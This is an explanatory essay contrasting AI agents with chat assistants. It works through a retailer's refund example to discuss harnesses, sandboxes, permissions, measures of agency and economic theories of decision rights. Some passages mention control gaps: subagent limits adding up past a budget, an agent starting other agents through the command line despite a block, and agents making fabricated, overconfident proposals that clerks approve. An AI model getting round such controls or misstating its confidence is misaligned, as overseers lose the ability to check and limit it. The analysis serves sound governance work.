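# How agentic AI differs from chat assistants: action, decision rights, and agents that create and reorganise other agents

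## Chat assistants, agents and the terms used here

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, receiving their results and choosing the next step. A chat assistant, the older product, answers a person's message with text and leaves any action to that person. The same model can power both, but the software around it and the authority people give the system differ. Some agents can now also start other agents, hand them parts of a task and change how they work together. A company has to choose how to divide work, authority, information and checking among its staff, which is called organisational design. How far groups of software agents present the same problem is an open question.

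### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large number of examples, adjusting the strengths of its internal connections when it predicts wrongly, and then train it further to follow instructions. When a person sends a message, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

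*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that the software resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message. A model's context is the text available to it when it produces its next output. Every model has a maximum context size, called the context window, which counts both input and output tokens.

A model must be built into a system before a customer can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

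Suppose a retailer has 400 complaints from customers who want their money back. A clerk pastes the first one into a chat window and asks what to do. The assistant replies that the lamp arrived broken and that store policy allows a full refund, and it drafts a polite answer to send. No money has moved yet, because the clerk still has to decide whether to agree and then open the payment system to issue the refund.

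### Tool calls and the loop

To get more than advice, a developer describes in the context some operations that other software can run, giving the name, purpose and required details of each. The retailer might offer one operation that looks up an order by its number and another that refunds a given amount on a given order. The model can then produce a tool call, which is still only text but is structured as a request that names the operation and fills in the details. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. Separate software reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the conversation.

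Anthropic describes the cycle in five steps. The software sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model's output comes back with a marker showing that it contains a tool call. The software runs the tool, then sends a new request with everything so far plus the result. It repeats this as long as the outputs contain tool calls. Bolin explains that in Codex the cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call, and that a single instruction from a person could set off hundreds of tool calls before then.

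For one complaint, the first tool call might look up the order and return a price of $140, a delivery date and a note that the customer had a refund last month. Because of that note, the second call fetches the earlier case. The third issues the refund, and a closing message reports it. A fixed script would have followed the same steps whatever the first call returned. Of the three calls, only the refund was a state-changing action, meaning one that alters something outside the conversation, such as a record, a file, a payment or a sent message.

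The boundary between chat assistants and agents is blurry. A chat assistant that searches the web before it answers also runs a short loop, often on the provider's servers, where the user never sees it. This loop retrieves information but doesn't change anything outside the chat, and people disagree about whether that makes the assistant an agent.

### The harness

Engineers call the software that runs the cycle a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes four conditions that must all hold while the task is running: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the context; and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. Some authors use "scaffold" only for the added tools and memory, and others use it for everything around the model; "harness" can cover both.

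The harness affects how well an agent works as well as what it is allowed to access. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of the field by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), cites an early demonstration of this. Researchers redesigned the interface between an agent and its computer, which substantially raised the agent's score on a software repair test without any change to the model. An agent's test results therefore always apply to a particular combination of model and harness.

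*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) separates two easily confused kinds of control inside the harness. The sandbox is an enforced boundary around what the agent can reach, and permissions determine what it may do inside that boundary without asking. Either can fail while the other works. In Codex, for instance, the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. If the retailer's payment provider supplies the refund tool, the sandbox will not stop an oversized payment.

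Permission is more useful for comparing systems when it is defined more broadly, as whatever the harness technically allows an agent to do by either route. Autonomy is how far the system proceeds without a person's intervention, and an operator can change it in seconds. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, describes a manual mode, in which the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command, and an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. The agent runs the same loop in both modes, and the automatic mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions.

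An instruction in the context is weaker than a permission. When the context fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A refund limit that a manager typed at the start of a long session could be gone by the 250th complaint, while a limit written into the payment tool would still apply.

### From chat windows to agents, 2022 to 2026

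When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, users typed questions and read answers in a chat window. In 2023 the company gave developers a standard way for its models to request tool calls. In late 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside tools and data, and in April 2025 OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex. Guo and colleagues describe how engineers' focus shifted over the same years, from the wording of the prompt to what enters the context, then to the harness, and most recently to training models for agent work.

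By mid-2026 commercial coding agents were starting worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel, but this was uncommon elsewhere. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, found that organisations used many agents but seldom connected them on purpose. This finding is an impression of the market based on consultations with a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, not a count.

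### Four ways to handle 400 refunds

Version A is the clerk with the chat window. In version B the retailer gives an agent tools for reading orders and preparing refunds. The agent goes through the complaints and fills in an amount and a reason for each, but a refund is paid only after a clerk approves it. In version C the agent issues refunds of up to $200 itself and passes anything larger to the clerk. OpenAI gives developers similar advice, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, which is to have agents hand high-risk decisions such as large refunds to a person. In version D one agent creates 20 others, gives each 20 complaints and sets the amount each may refund.

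Marketing copy could call B, C and D all "agentic". The word runs together three separate questions.

| Version | Can the system act? | May it decide? | Can it create or rearrange other agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advice to a clerk | No | No | No |
| B: prepares refunds, waits for approval | Yes | No | No |
| C: refunds up to $200 | Yes | Yes, up to the limit | No |
| D: creates 20 agents and sets their limits | Yes | Yes, including how much others may decide | Yes |

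Moving from A to B takes new software. The move from B to C is a bigger step for the retailer, even though it may take only one changed line of configuration, because nobody checks a $190 refund before the money leaves. The agent has gained a decision right, which is the recognised authority to make a given choice, as distinct from the technical ability to carry it out. This authority comes from a principal, the person, organisation or agent that an agent acts for and whose instructions it should follow. Reid and colleagues use "authorisation" for the practice of making sure that each agent acts with a mandate from its principal.

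An agent's permissions can be broader or narrower than its decision rights. If the manager has set a limit of $200 but the payment tool accepts any amount, the agent has permission to make payments it has no right to make, and only its instructions prevent it from doing so. If the tool rejects payments above $100, the agent has the right to make payments between $100 and $200 but not the permission.

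The three answers do not have to rise together, though the table might suggest that they do. An agent could create 20 others to handle the complaints but let them only prepare refunds for a clerk to approve. That system would create agents without deciding anything about money. Or the retailer could order its clerks to pay whatever the chat assistant recommends. The assistant still could not act, but in practice it would make the decision.

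In version D, the orchestrator is the agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. One technical reason to divide the work this way is that the details of 400 cases need not fit into one context window. In Claude Code, each subagent has its own context window and returns only a summary.

The same separation can hide overspending. Suppose the retailer also wants to spend no more than $10,000 on the whole batch. In version C, one agent pays every refund under the limit and can keep a running total. In version D, with a limit of $200 per complaint, each subagent can spend at most $4,000, but the 20 together could pay out $80,000 without any of them breaking its limit. A person or a piece of software therefore has to track their combined spending.

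### The loop in symbols

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give a formal version of all this. An agent has four parts. Φ is its reasoning policy, in practice the language model. 𝒜 is its set of possible actions, which means every tool it has with every valid way of filling in the details. M is its memory, and π is its decision function, which takes the history so far and returns the next action. The model does the work of π: it reads the history, generates some reasoning and selects a tool call. Leaving out the index that tells one agent from another, a single pass through the loop is

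αₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(αₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, αₜ, oₜ).

At step t, the agent applies π to the history hₜ to get an action αₜ. The environment E, which is everything the tools can reach, returns an observation oₜ. The update function f then adds the action and observation to the history, shortening it if it no longer fits the context window, to produce hₜ₊₁, which the agent uses at the next step. The first history, h₀, contains only the task description, s₀. In version C, s₀ would be the complaints and the refund policy, α₀ might be an order look-up, and o₀ might be the order record.

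A state-changing action alters E, although the notation makes E look like a fixed function. For example, after a refund goes through, the same look-up returns a different balance, and a repeated refund pays the customer twice.

An agent system has four parts, written S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, which may contain only one. E is the environment they share. C is the communication topology, which lists which agents can exchange messages. Ω is the orchestration policy, which sets how to combine the agents' outputs, whether an orchestrator can override a subagent, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when to stop. Together, C and Ω describe most of a coordination structure, which is the arrangement of which agent assigns work, which agents communicate and who checks results.

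Kim and colleagues compare four topologies in their experiments. In a centralised system, the orchestrator exchanges messages with each subagent, but the subagents do not message each other, so version D has 20 links. In a decentralised system, every agent can message every other agent, so 20 agents form 190 pairs. In an independent system, agents only send their results to an aggregator, which joins the results without comparing them. A hybrid system keeps the orchestrator and adds some links between subagents.

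None of the four parts of S carries a time index. Kim and colleagues chose each architecture before the run began, as a controlled comparison requires. Version D doesn't fit this fixed description, because its agents change the system during the task. Spawning means that an agent creates a new agent during a task, so A starts with one member and soon has 21. Reconfiguration means that an agent changes its own or other agents' instructions, tools, roles or connections, which changes s₀, 𝒜, C or Ω. For example, the orchestrator might find that one subagent has approved all of its first 15 refunds, and then lower that subagent's limit or assign another subagent to check the rest. This reconfigures the group without adding an agent.

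Creating and reorganising agents can both take the form of ordinary tool calls. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists "orchestration" as a kind of tool, beside those for fetching data and taking action, and one of its examples is a refund agent that another agent calls. A harness can therefore allow or block spawning as it can a payment. The block works only if no other tool can get round it, and an agent with unrestricted command-line access may be able to start a second agent by typing the command a person would use.

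## Definitions: what makes a system an agent rather than a chat assistant

The line between agents and chat assistants depends partly on how people choose to use the word "agent", so no experiment can settle it. A good definition still has to classify the clear cases correctly and draw the line at a difference that matters to the people who need it, such as a retailer deciding how far to trust software with refunds. Philosophers call this way of testing definitions conceptual analysis. The four refund systems are the test cases here: A advises a clerk, B prepares refunds for approval, C pays refunds of up to $200 itself, and D creates 20 other agents and sets their limits.

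### Thermostats and payroll programs

Computer scientists were arguing about the word "agent" long before language models existed. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions then in use. In the broadest, from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab defined autonomous agents more strictly, as systems that inhabit a complex, changing environment, act in it autonomously and by doing so achieve the goals their designers set. Franklin and Graesser were not sure that even this definition excluded a payroll program.

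Franklin and Graesser's own definition adds conditions. An autonomous agent must be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, pursue its own agenda, and act in a way that affects what it senses later. The payroll program doesn't qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it stops after each run until someone calls it again. A thermostat does qualify, because switching on the heating changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result but conceded that their class of agents was probably too large to be useful without further conditions.

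Whether version A passes depends on what counts as its environment. Within the conversation, it senses, acts and influences its later input much as a thermostat does, because its reply affects what the clerk types next. But it does nothing in the retailer's payment system. Franklin and Graesser held that a system is an agent only relative to some environment (a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark). In explaining their definition, they also wrote that an agent doesn't need anyone to supply its input or use its output. This condition would exclude version A, and also version B, since a clerk has to act on what B prepares, but they left it out of the definition itself. C and D pass either way, but so does the thermostat, so the definition is little help to a retailer choosing between them.

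### Measuring by degree

Later authors mostly stopped asking whether a system is an agent and asked how agentic it is. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) wrote in an OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, that no clear line divided agents from systems like GPT-4. They proposed "agenticness" instead, meaning how well a system adapts as it pursues complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, named four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out four dimensions with numbered levels from 0 to 5. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rated only autonomy, on a scale from 1 to 5. Counting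 the four parts of agenticness, these papers propose 13 dimensions, many of which overlap.

Some of them describe how much a system can take on. Shavit and colleagues include the difficulty and range of its goals, and the complexity of its environment, which grows with the number of fields, parties and outside tools. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for goal complexity, a level 2 system pursues one goal through a longer sequence of actions, and a level 3 system can break a goal into subgoals. Their scale for generality runs from a single specialised task to everything the human mind can do. Version A scores well on these measures. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5, a chat assistant without tools, at level 3 on both scales because it could handle complicated requests in several fields. A clerk can ask version A to translate a letter, for example, while version C has only its refund tools.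 Version C is therefore closer to the Waymo self-driving car, which they put at level 2 for generality because it masters one bundle of related tasks.

Other dimensions describe how much the person leaves for the system to decide. Chan and colleagues call a task underspecified when the system gets a goal without instructions for reaching it. In their example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, follows the references and compiles the notes, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. They also include goal-directedness, meaning how far a system acts as if built to reach a measurable objective, and long-term planning, in which decisions depend on one another over time. In version A the clerk chooses every step. In B and C the agent chooses which records to look up, and in D the orchestrator also chooses how to divide the work. Adaptability, which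 Shavit and colleagues describe as the ability to cope with the unexpected, would barely differ across the four versions if the same model read any unusual complaint in each.

The remaining characteristic that Chan and colleagues name is directness of impact, the degree to which a system affects the world with no person in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "efficacy" combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it acts in. A minor effect scores 1 in a simulation, 2 in a "mediated" environment, where everything passes through a person, and 3 in a physical one. Versions A and B score 2. Version C fits none of these environments, because a bank transfer is real, needs no person and moves no physical object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own cases, is hard to place for the same reason. They describe it as working mainly through people but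 able to act more directly by calling other software, and they score it 3. That score seems right for C and D as well.

The last group of dimensions measures how much the system does without the person's involvement, which Shavit and colleagues call independent execution. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels used for self-driving cars. At level 2 the person must stay engaged, at level 3 the system does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions, and at level 4 it does everything alone under certain circumstances. Version C is at level 4, and its $200 limit defines those circumstances.

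Feng and colleagues define each level by the role that remains for the user:

1. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can edit what the agent has done or take over at any point.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the task.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature for something consequential.
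5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

To show that the level is a design choice, they describe one agent, with the same model, tools and request, at all five levels.

Version A is at level 1 and version C at level 4. Version B is hard to place. If the clerk can only accept or reject each refund, the clerk is an approver and B is at level 4 with C, although only C pays out money that nobody has checked. If the clerk can correct the amounts, B looks more like level 2. Feng and colleagues also write that an agent which must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, which suggests a lower level for B. Version D is also hard to place, because they count an agent as a user when it makes the original request, so each subagent's user is the orchestrator. The retailer could be an approver of the orchestrator's work while the orchestrator only observes its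 subagents.

Shavit et al. and Chan et al. don't give numbered levels, so the scores in their rows below only show how the four versions rank against each other. All the scores are judgement calls.

| Account | Dimension | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| | Environmental complexity | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
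| | Adaptability | High | High | High | High |
| | Independent execution | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| | Directness of impact | Low | Low | High | High |
| | Goal-directedness | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| | Long-term planning | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
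| | Efficacy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| | Goal complexity | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| | Generality | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Feng and colleagues | User's role | 1 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 4 |

A total score would be misleading, since the plain chat assistant scores higher than version C on three of the 13 rows. Versions B and C differ mainly in directness, efficacy and the measures of independence. No row specifically covers creating other agents, so this ability raises version D's score only indirectly, through planning and the complexity of its surroundings.

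### Changing another system's records

An organisation writing a policy may still want a yes-or-no rule. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, report the rule that a global bank uses. Under that rule, a system is agentic if it pursues a goal for someone by working out and carrying out its own sequence of actions, and those actions call on other systems and change their state. Ali and colleagues argue that changing the state of other systems separates an agentic system from a conversational assistant. It also makes the system riskier, because its errors spread into records and later decisions.

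They put the rule in symbols. Let sₜ be the state of the environment at step t and aₜ the action, which may be a tool call, a message or a piece of text. A tool call leads to a new state

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ),

which means that the next state depends, with some element of chance, on the present state and the action. This covers every tool call, including those that only read, for which sₜ₊₁ = sₜ unless something else intervenes. To match the bank's wording, then, a system must have at least one state-changing tool call, which can make sₜ₊₁ differ from sₜ.

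Version A fails this test, and C and D pass. Version B passes narrowly if it saves the refunds it prepares in the retailer's system, because a pending refund is a new record even though no money has moved. The thermostat fails because its designer fixed its one response in advance. But the test also excludes an agent that spends six hours choosing which court records to read and then writes a report. It would even exclude the literature-review system that Chan and colleagues used to illustrate growing agency, if that system only reads and summarises. These exclusions are acceptable to a bank worried about corrupted records, but probably not to someone who wants to know how much judgement people have handed over to software.

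Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, draws the line differently. Ferreira scores types of system on nine general elements of agency, giving 1 for full presence, ½ for partial presence and 0 for absence, and averages the scores. A thermostat and a scheduled automation rule each score 22%, a chatbot without memory 33%, a chat assistant with memory and tools 39%, and a coding agent 56%. To count as an agent, a system must have at least part of five particular elements. The chatbot without memory lacks one of these, significance appraisal, which means weighing how much a situation matters using something beyond the current input. The chatbot can refuse a harmful request, but it judges only the current conversation, whereas the assistant with tools considers what a consequential tool call would cause before making it.

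The difference between 33% and 39% is therefore half a point out of nine, on one element. Ferreira flags the chatbot as a borderline case and offers the scheme as theory, without empirical results. The scheme is useful for the reasoning behind the half point, which is that adding memory or tools makes no difference unless they affect what the system chooses to do. A refund agent that only compares each amount with $200 resembles a thermostat comparing the room's temperature with its setting. One that weighs a customer's earlier refund against the cost of a mistake has the missing element. The bank's rule could treat both agents alike, since they change the same records. A chat assistant that remembers a deadline and brings it up again might meet Ferreira's criterion without changing any record outside the chat.

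### Chat products with tools

One objection to separating agents from chat assistants is that chat products now call tools themselves. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) classes ChatGPT as a traditional system and, citing Shavit and colleagues, states that it would not be agentic on its own. That was reasonable for a chat window that only returned text, but ChatGPT now links to other applications. A user who has connected an email account can discuss a letter and have it sent without leaving the conversation.

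The objection works against any attempt to sort products by their interface. It is weaker against the distinction itself, which can apply to a deployment, meaning a model together with its tools, its permissions and the people around it. A support assistant that can read orders and one that can also refund them may look identical to the customer, yet only the second meets the bank's rule. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which is also a chat-based system, one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, though the comparison is imperfect because the underlying models differ too. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's writing tool ChatGPT Canvas at level 1 and its browsing agent Operator at level 2. Classifying a chat product therefore requires knowing which tools are connected, whether any of them have write access, and which calls wait for a person's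 approval.

### Advice that people follow

Text can also affect the world when a person acts on it. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agent systems, contrasts a chatbot that writes malicious code, which a person then deploys, with an agent that hacks websites by itself. The harm to the victim may be the same in both cases.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale partly accounts for the effects a system has through people. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for efficacy rather than 0 because its answers influence what people think and decide. A system with substantial, lasting effects through people scores 3, the same as one with minor physical effects. So a chat assistant that thousands of doctors consult could matter more than a robot that sorts parcels.

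A chat assistant's reader can refuse to follow its output, but this matters only if readers sometimes do refuse. Clerks ordered to follow version A cannot refuse, and version B has a similar weakness because approvals can become meaningless. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem at level 4, since users who have lost interest approve with less care. A clerk who clears 400 prepared refunds in half an hour spends an average of 4.5 seconds on each. A software diagram would show a person between the agent and the money in either case, so records of how often clerks reject or correct a refund are better evidence of how direct the system's impact is.

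### Ordinary automation under a new name

"Agentic" may also be a marketing word for software that companies have had for years. Researchers do not use it consistently either. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agentic AI with "traditional AI agents", which carry out specific tasks by following set instructions, so in that usage a system can be an agent without being agentic.

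Ali and colleagues supply better evidence for the suspicion. They distinguish a workflow, in which designers fix the order of the steps and a model carries out some of them, from a system in which the model decides the order. Most of the company deployments they saw were workflows with some agentic steps. They also describe how the bank compared ten agent platforms by having a panel watch vendors' demonstrations and score each platform on nine capabilities, including memory, planning and tool use. The scores moved together almost perfectly. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a set of ratings agree, was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, and eight of the nine capabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the total. Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good overall impression lifts every score. Some platforms may have been better at everything, and the bank did not keep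 the individual raters' scores that would have shown how far they agreed. Still, a buyer who has only seen a demonstration has little basis for separating a product's planning ability from the quality of its presentation.

A buyer can still test whether a system is a workflow or an agent. The retailer could add a note about an earlier refund to one of the orders and see whether the system's next step changes, which it would not in a fixed script. Acting without a person is not enough to make a system an agent, since a script can also pay out money without one. Chan and colleagues describe many factory robots as autonomous without agency, because they run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. An agent differs from a chat assistant because it acts, and from a script because it chooses its steps. Ali and colleagues advise buyers to look for the least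 autonomous system that reliably gets the job done, which will often be a workflow.

### A property of deployments, with separate parts

If the distinction between agent and assistant depends on the deployment, a system's classification can become out of date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a new tool or setting can greatly change a system's profile. Feng and colleagues account for this in their proposal for "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed, for instance if the agent gained a tool that can alter a database.

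They also suggest that a tester find the level by running the agent on a set of tasks without help, then allowing approvals, then advice, and so on until it reaches a required success rate. This measures the least help the agent needs, whereas Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's designers meant it to run without a user. Version B might well complete every refund unaided and earn a 5, even though the retailer makes it wait for a clerk each time. A certifier would therefore have to inspect the approval settings too.

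The parts can also vary independently. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, and another that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user. The calculator agent has more autonomy but less power to act. Among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's cases, Waymo's car ranks higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on generality. In the refund example, raising version C's limit from $200 to $2,000 would make the largest unchecked refund ten times bigger without changing the system's planning or generality.

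None of the 13 dimensions covers decision rights, so an agent that pays $190 with the manager's authority scores the same as one that pays it without that authority. In 1996, Franklin and Graesser noted that "agent" has two ordinary meanings, one who acts and one who acts for another with permission, and chose to define only the first. Ferreira treats authority as a separate question and uses "mandate" to mean a record of what a principal has authorised and can revoke. A system can be an agent without a mandate, and a thermostat, which is not an agent, has a mandate of sorts in the temperature someone sets.

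## Decision rights: who may propose, approve, carry out and check an action

A retailer that lets an AI agent handle refunds has to decide who may propose a refund, who approves it, who pays it, and who checks afterwards whether it was right. Economists studied how companies divide these jobs long before software could do any of them. Their theories are about people, so each one needs checking against what AI agents are like.

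### Four steps in a decision

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps. Initiation means proposing how to use the organisation's resources. Ratification means choosing which proposals go ahead. Implementation means carrying them out, and monitoring means measuring how well the people involved performed and rewarding them for it. The same people usually propose a decision and carry it out, so the paper groups initiation and implementation as "decision management". It calls ratification and monitoring "decision control".

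Fama and Jensen wanted to explain why large companies survive even though the managers who make the important decisions bear few of the gains and losses, which fall mostly on shareholders. A manager with little to lose might buy a rival firm just to run a bigger company. They argued that such organisations limit this problem by never letting one person both manage and control the same decision. A division head can propose a factory and build it, but someone else approves the plan and judges the results. They described the same pattern in large corporations, big law and accounting partnerships, mutual insurers and nonprofits, all of which have a board of some kind at the top. Auditors also recommend this separation much lower in an organisation. For example, an employee who sends out bills should not also receive or record customers' payments.

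Separating the right to propose from the right to approve has drawbacks, and some organisations do without it. In a small firm where one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge, letting them approve their own proposals is more efficient. The usual safeguard is that they also own the business, so their mistakes cost them money.

An AI agent cannot have that safeguard, because it owns nothing and loses nothing when a refund is wrong. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, the retailer should therefore separate management from control for refunds large enough to matter. This stretches their argument somewhat. Their evidence is that surviving organisations share certain features, which is weaker than seeing what happens when a firm removes a control. They were also worried about self-interest, whereas a refund agent may misread an invoice. Still, an approver who can catch a dishonest refund can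 usually catch a mistaken one too.

The four refund systems divide the steps as follows.

| Step | A: advice to a clerk | B: waits for approval | C: refunds up to $200 | D: creates 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Assistant, when the clerk asks | Agent | Agent | Subagents |
| Ratification | Clerk | Clerk | Agent up to $200, clerk above | Subagents, up to limits the orchestrator sets |
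| Implementation | Clerk | Agent, after approval | Agent | Subagents |
| Monitoring | Manager | Manager | Manager, if anyone | Orchestrator, and the manager if anyone |

Version B fits Fama and Jensen's pattern best. In version A, the clerk both approves a refund and pays it. In version C, the agent can propose, approve and pay any refund up to $200, which leaves monitoring as the only control.

The table leaves out a second decision in version D: how much each subagent may spend. The orchestrator proposes, approves and applies those limits without anyone else's involvement. This decision matters more than any single refund. The retailer could have a clerk approve the orchestrator's plan, including its 20 limits and a total, before any subagent starts work. The clerk would then approve one decision instead of 400, and the approved limits would cap the loss.

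Monitoring needs more deliberate planning with agents than with staff. Fama and Jensen observed that colleagues learn a lot about one another with little effort while working together, and that firms use this knowledge. People share what they know because a good reputation helps their careers. Subagents have no careers, and in version D they don't see one another's work unless someone connects them. If the retailer wants one agent to check another, it has to assign the job. Even then, two agents running the same model may misread the same invoice in the same way, so giving the steps to different agents does not guarantee an independent check.

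### Where the knowledge is

An approver has to know enough to judge the proposed action. Fama and Jensen use the term "specific knowledge" for detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another, an idea Jensen and William Meckling developed in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992). An organisation can pass the knowledge to whoever has the right to decide, or give the right to whoever has the knowledge. If it keeps decisions at the top, some will go wrong because head office doesn't know the local facts, but if it delegates them, some will go wrong because the people deciding want something different from what the owners want. Jensen and Meckling argued for placing each decision right where the total cost of these two problems is lowest.

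Software lets agents pass knowledge to each other quickly, but passing it between agents and people is slow in both directions. An orchestrator can copy 20 case files to a subagent in moments if they fit its context window, while a clerk might need an afternoon to read them. The clerk also knows things that nobody has written down, such as that a courier dropped a pallet of lamps last Tuesday.

This suggests delegating refunds to the agent when the order record contains every relevant fact, and leaving the rest to the clerk. A $200 limit separates the two groups only crudely, because a $60 complaint may be unusual and a $900 refund for a cancelled order may be routine. The limit does control the size of a mistake, so a careful retailer might use both tests.

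Whoever delegates a decision right can also take it back. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the assertion that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Formal authority therefore stays at the top, and a firm can delegate only informally, through a working relationship in which both sides find it worthwhile to keep their promises. Similarly, the retailer in version C can cut the agent's limit to zero at any time. It doesn't need to keep a promise to the agent, because the agent won't reduce its effort or resign in response. However, the retailer can't easily reverse a payment that has already reached a customer's bank.

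### Formal and real authority

A person can hold the right to decide and still have little influence on what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In the paper's model, a person can have formal authority without real authority when they know too little to use their right to decide.

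A principal and an agent can choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one is bad enough that choosing blindly is not worth the risk. The principal learns what each project would yield with probability E, which rises with her effort, and the agent learns it with probability e. Suppose the principal keeps formal authority. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its own favourite and she approves it, because the proposal is better for her than guessing or doing nothing. If neither is informed, she chooses no project. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

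In version B, each complaint requires a small choice of this kind, between a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement and a refusal. Suppose the agent works out the best answer in 80% of cases, so e = 0.8. At first the clerk has time to look properly into 30% of the complaints. Then the retailer puts the same clerk in charge of many agents, and the figure drops to 5%.

| What happens | E = 0.3 | E = 0.05 |
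|---|---|---|
| The clerk knows the facts and decides | 30% | 5% |
| The clerk approves what the agent proposes | 56% | 76% |
| Neither knows, and nothing happens | 14% | 19% |

The agent's share rises from 56% to 76% of all cases, and from 65% to 94% of the cases in which somebody makes a decision. The clerk still has to approve every refund, and the organisation chart would look the same before and after the change.

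How much this matters depends on how far the agent's favourite option suits the principal. Aghion and Tirole write B for the principal's gain from her own best project and α for the fraction of B she can expect from the agent's choice. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If α is 0.9, the drop in E from 0.3 to 0.05 lowers this from about 0.80B to 0.73B. If α is 0.5, it falls from 0.58B to 0.43B, roughly twice the loss. The retailer can weigh that loss against the hours the clerk no longer spends on investigation. If an agent's choices are nearly always good, thin review may be a sensible way to save time.

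The agent in the model is a person who gets a private benefit from some projects, such as perks, easier work or a chance to show off their ability, and who has to make an effort to find out which project is which. One of Aghion and Tirole's main results is that closer supervision discourages initiative, because an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. With a human agent, e would therefore rise above 0.8 when the clerk's attention fell, and the agent's share would be between 76% and 95%.

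An AI agent gets no wage, perks or promotion, and developers and operators set how much work it puts into a case by choosing its model, instructions and computing budget. Holding e at 0.8 is therefore a fairly natural assumption for software, though it is a simplification for an employee. The agent's choices differ from the principal's for other reasons. For example, an agent told to close complaints quickly may refund too readily, because customers stop writing once they are refunded. The 76% figure holds whatever the reason for the difference, but Aghion and Tirole's advice on motivating the agent depends on that reason and carries over poorly to software.

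The model also assumes that an agent that has learned nothing will admit it and recommend doing nothing, since a random project might hurt the agent too. This assumption fits AI agents poorly. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers and misstated confidence among the known faults of language models. If the refund agent makes a confident proposal in the 19% of cases where neither it nor the clerk knows the answer, and the clerk can't tell these proposals from the others, the clerk will approve them as well. The agent would then settle 95% of cases, a fifth of them with no real basis.

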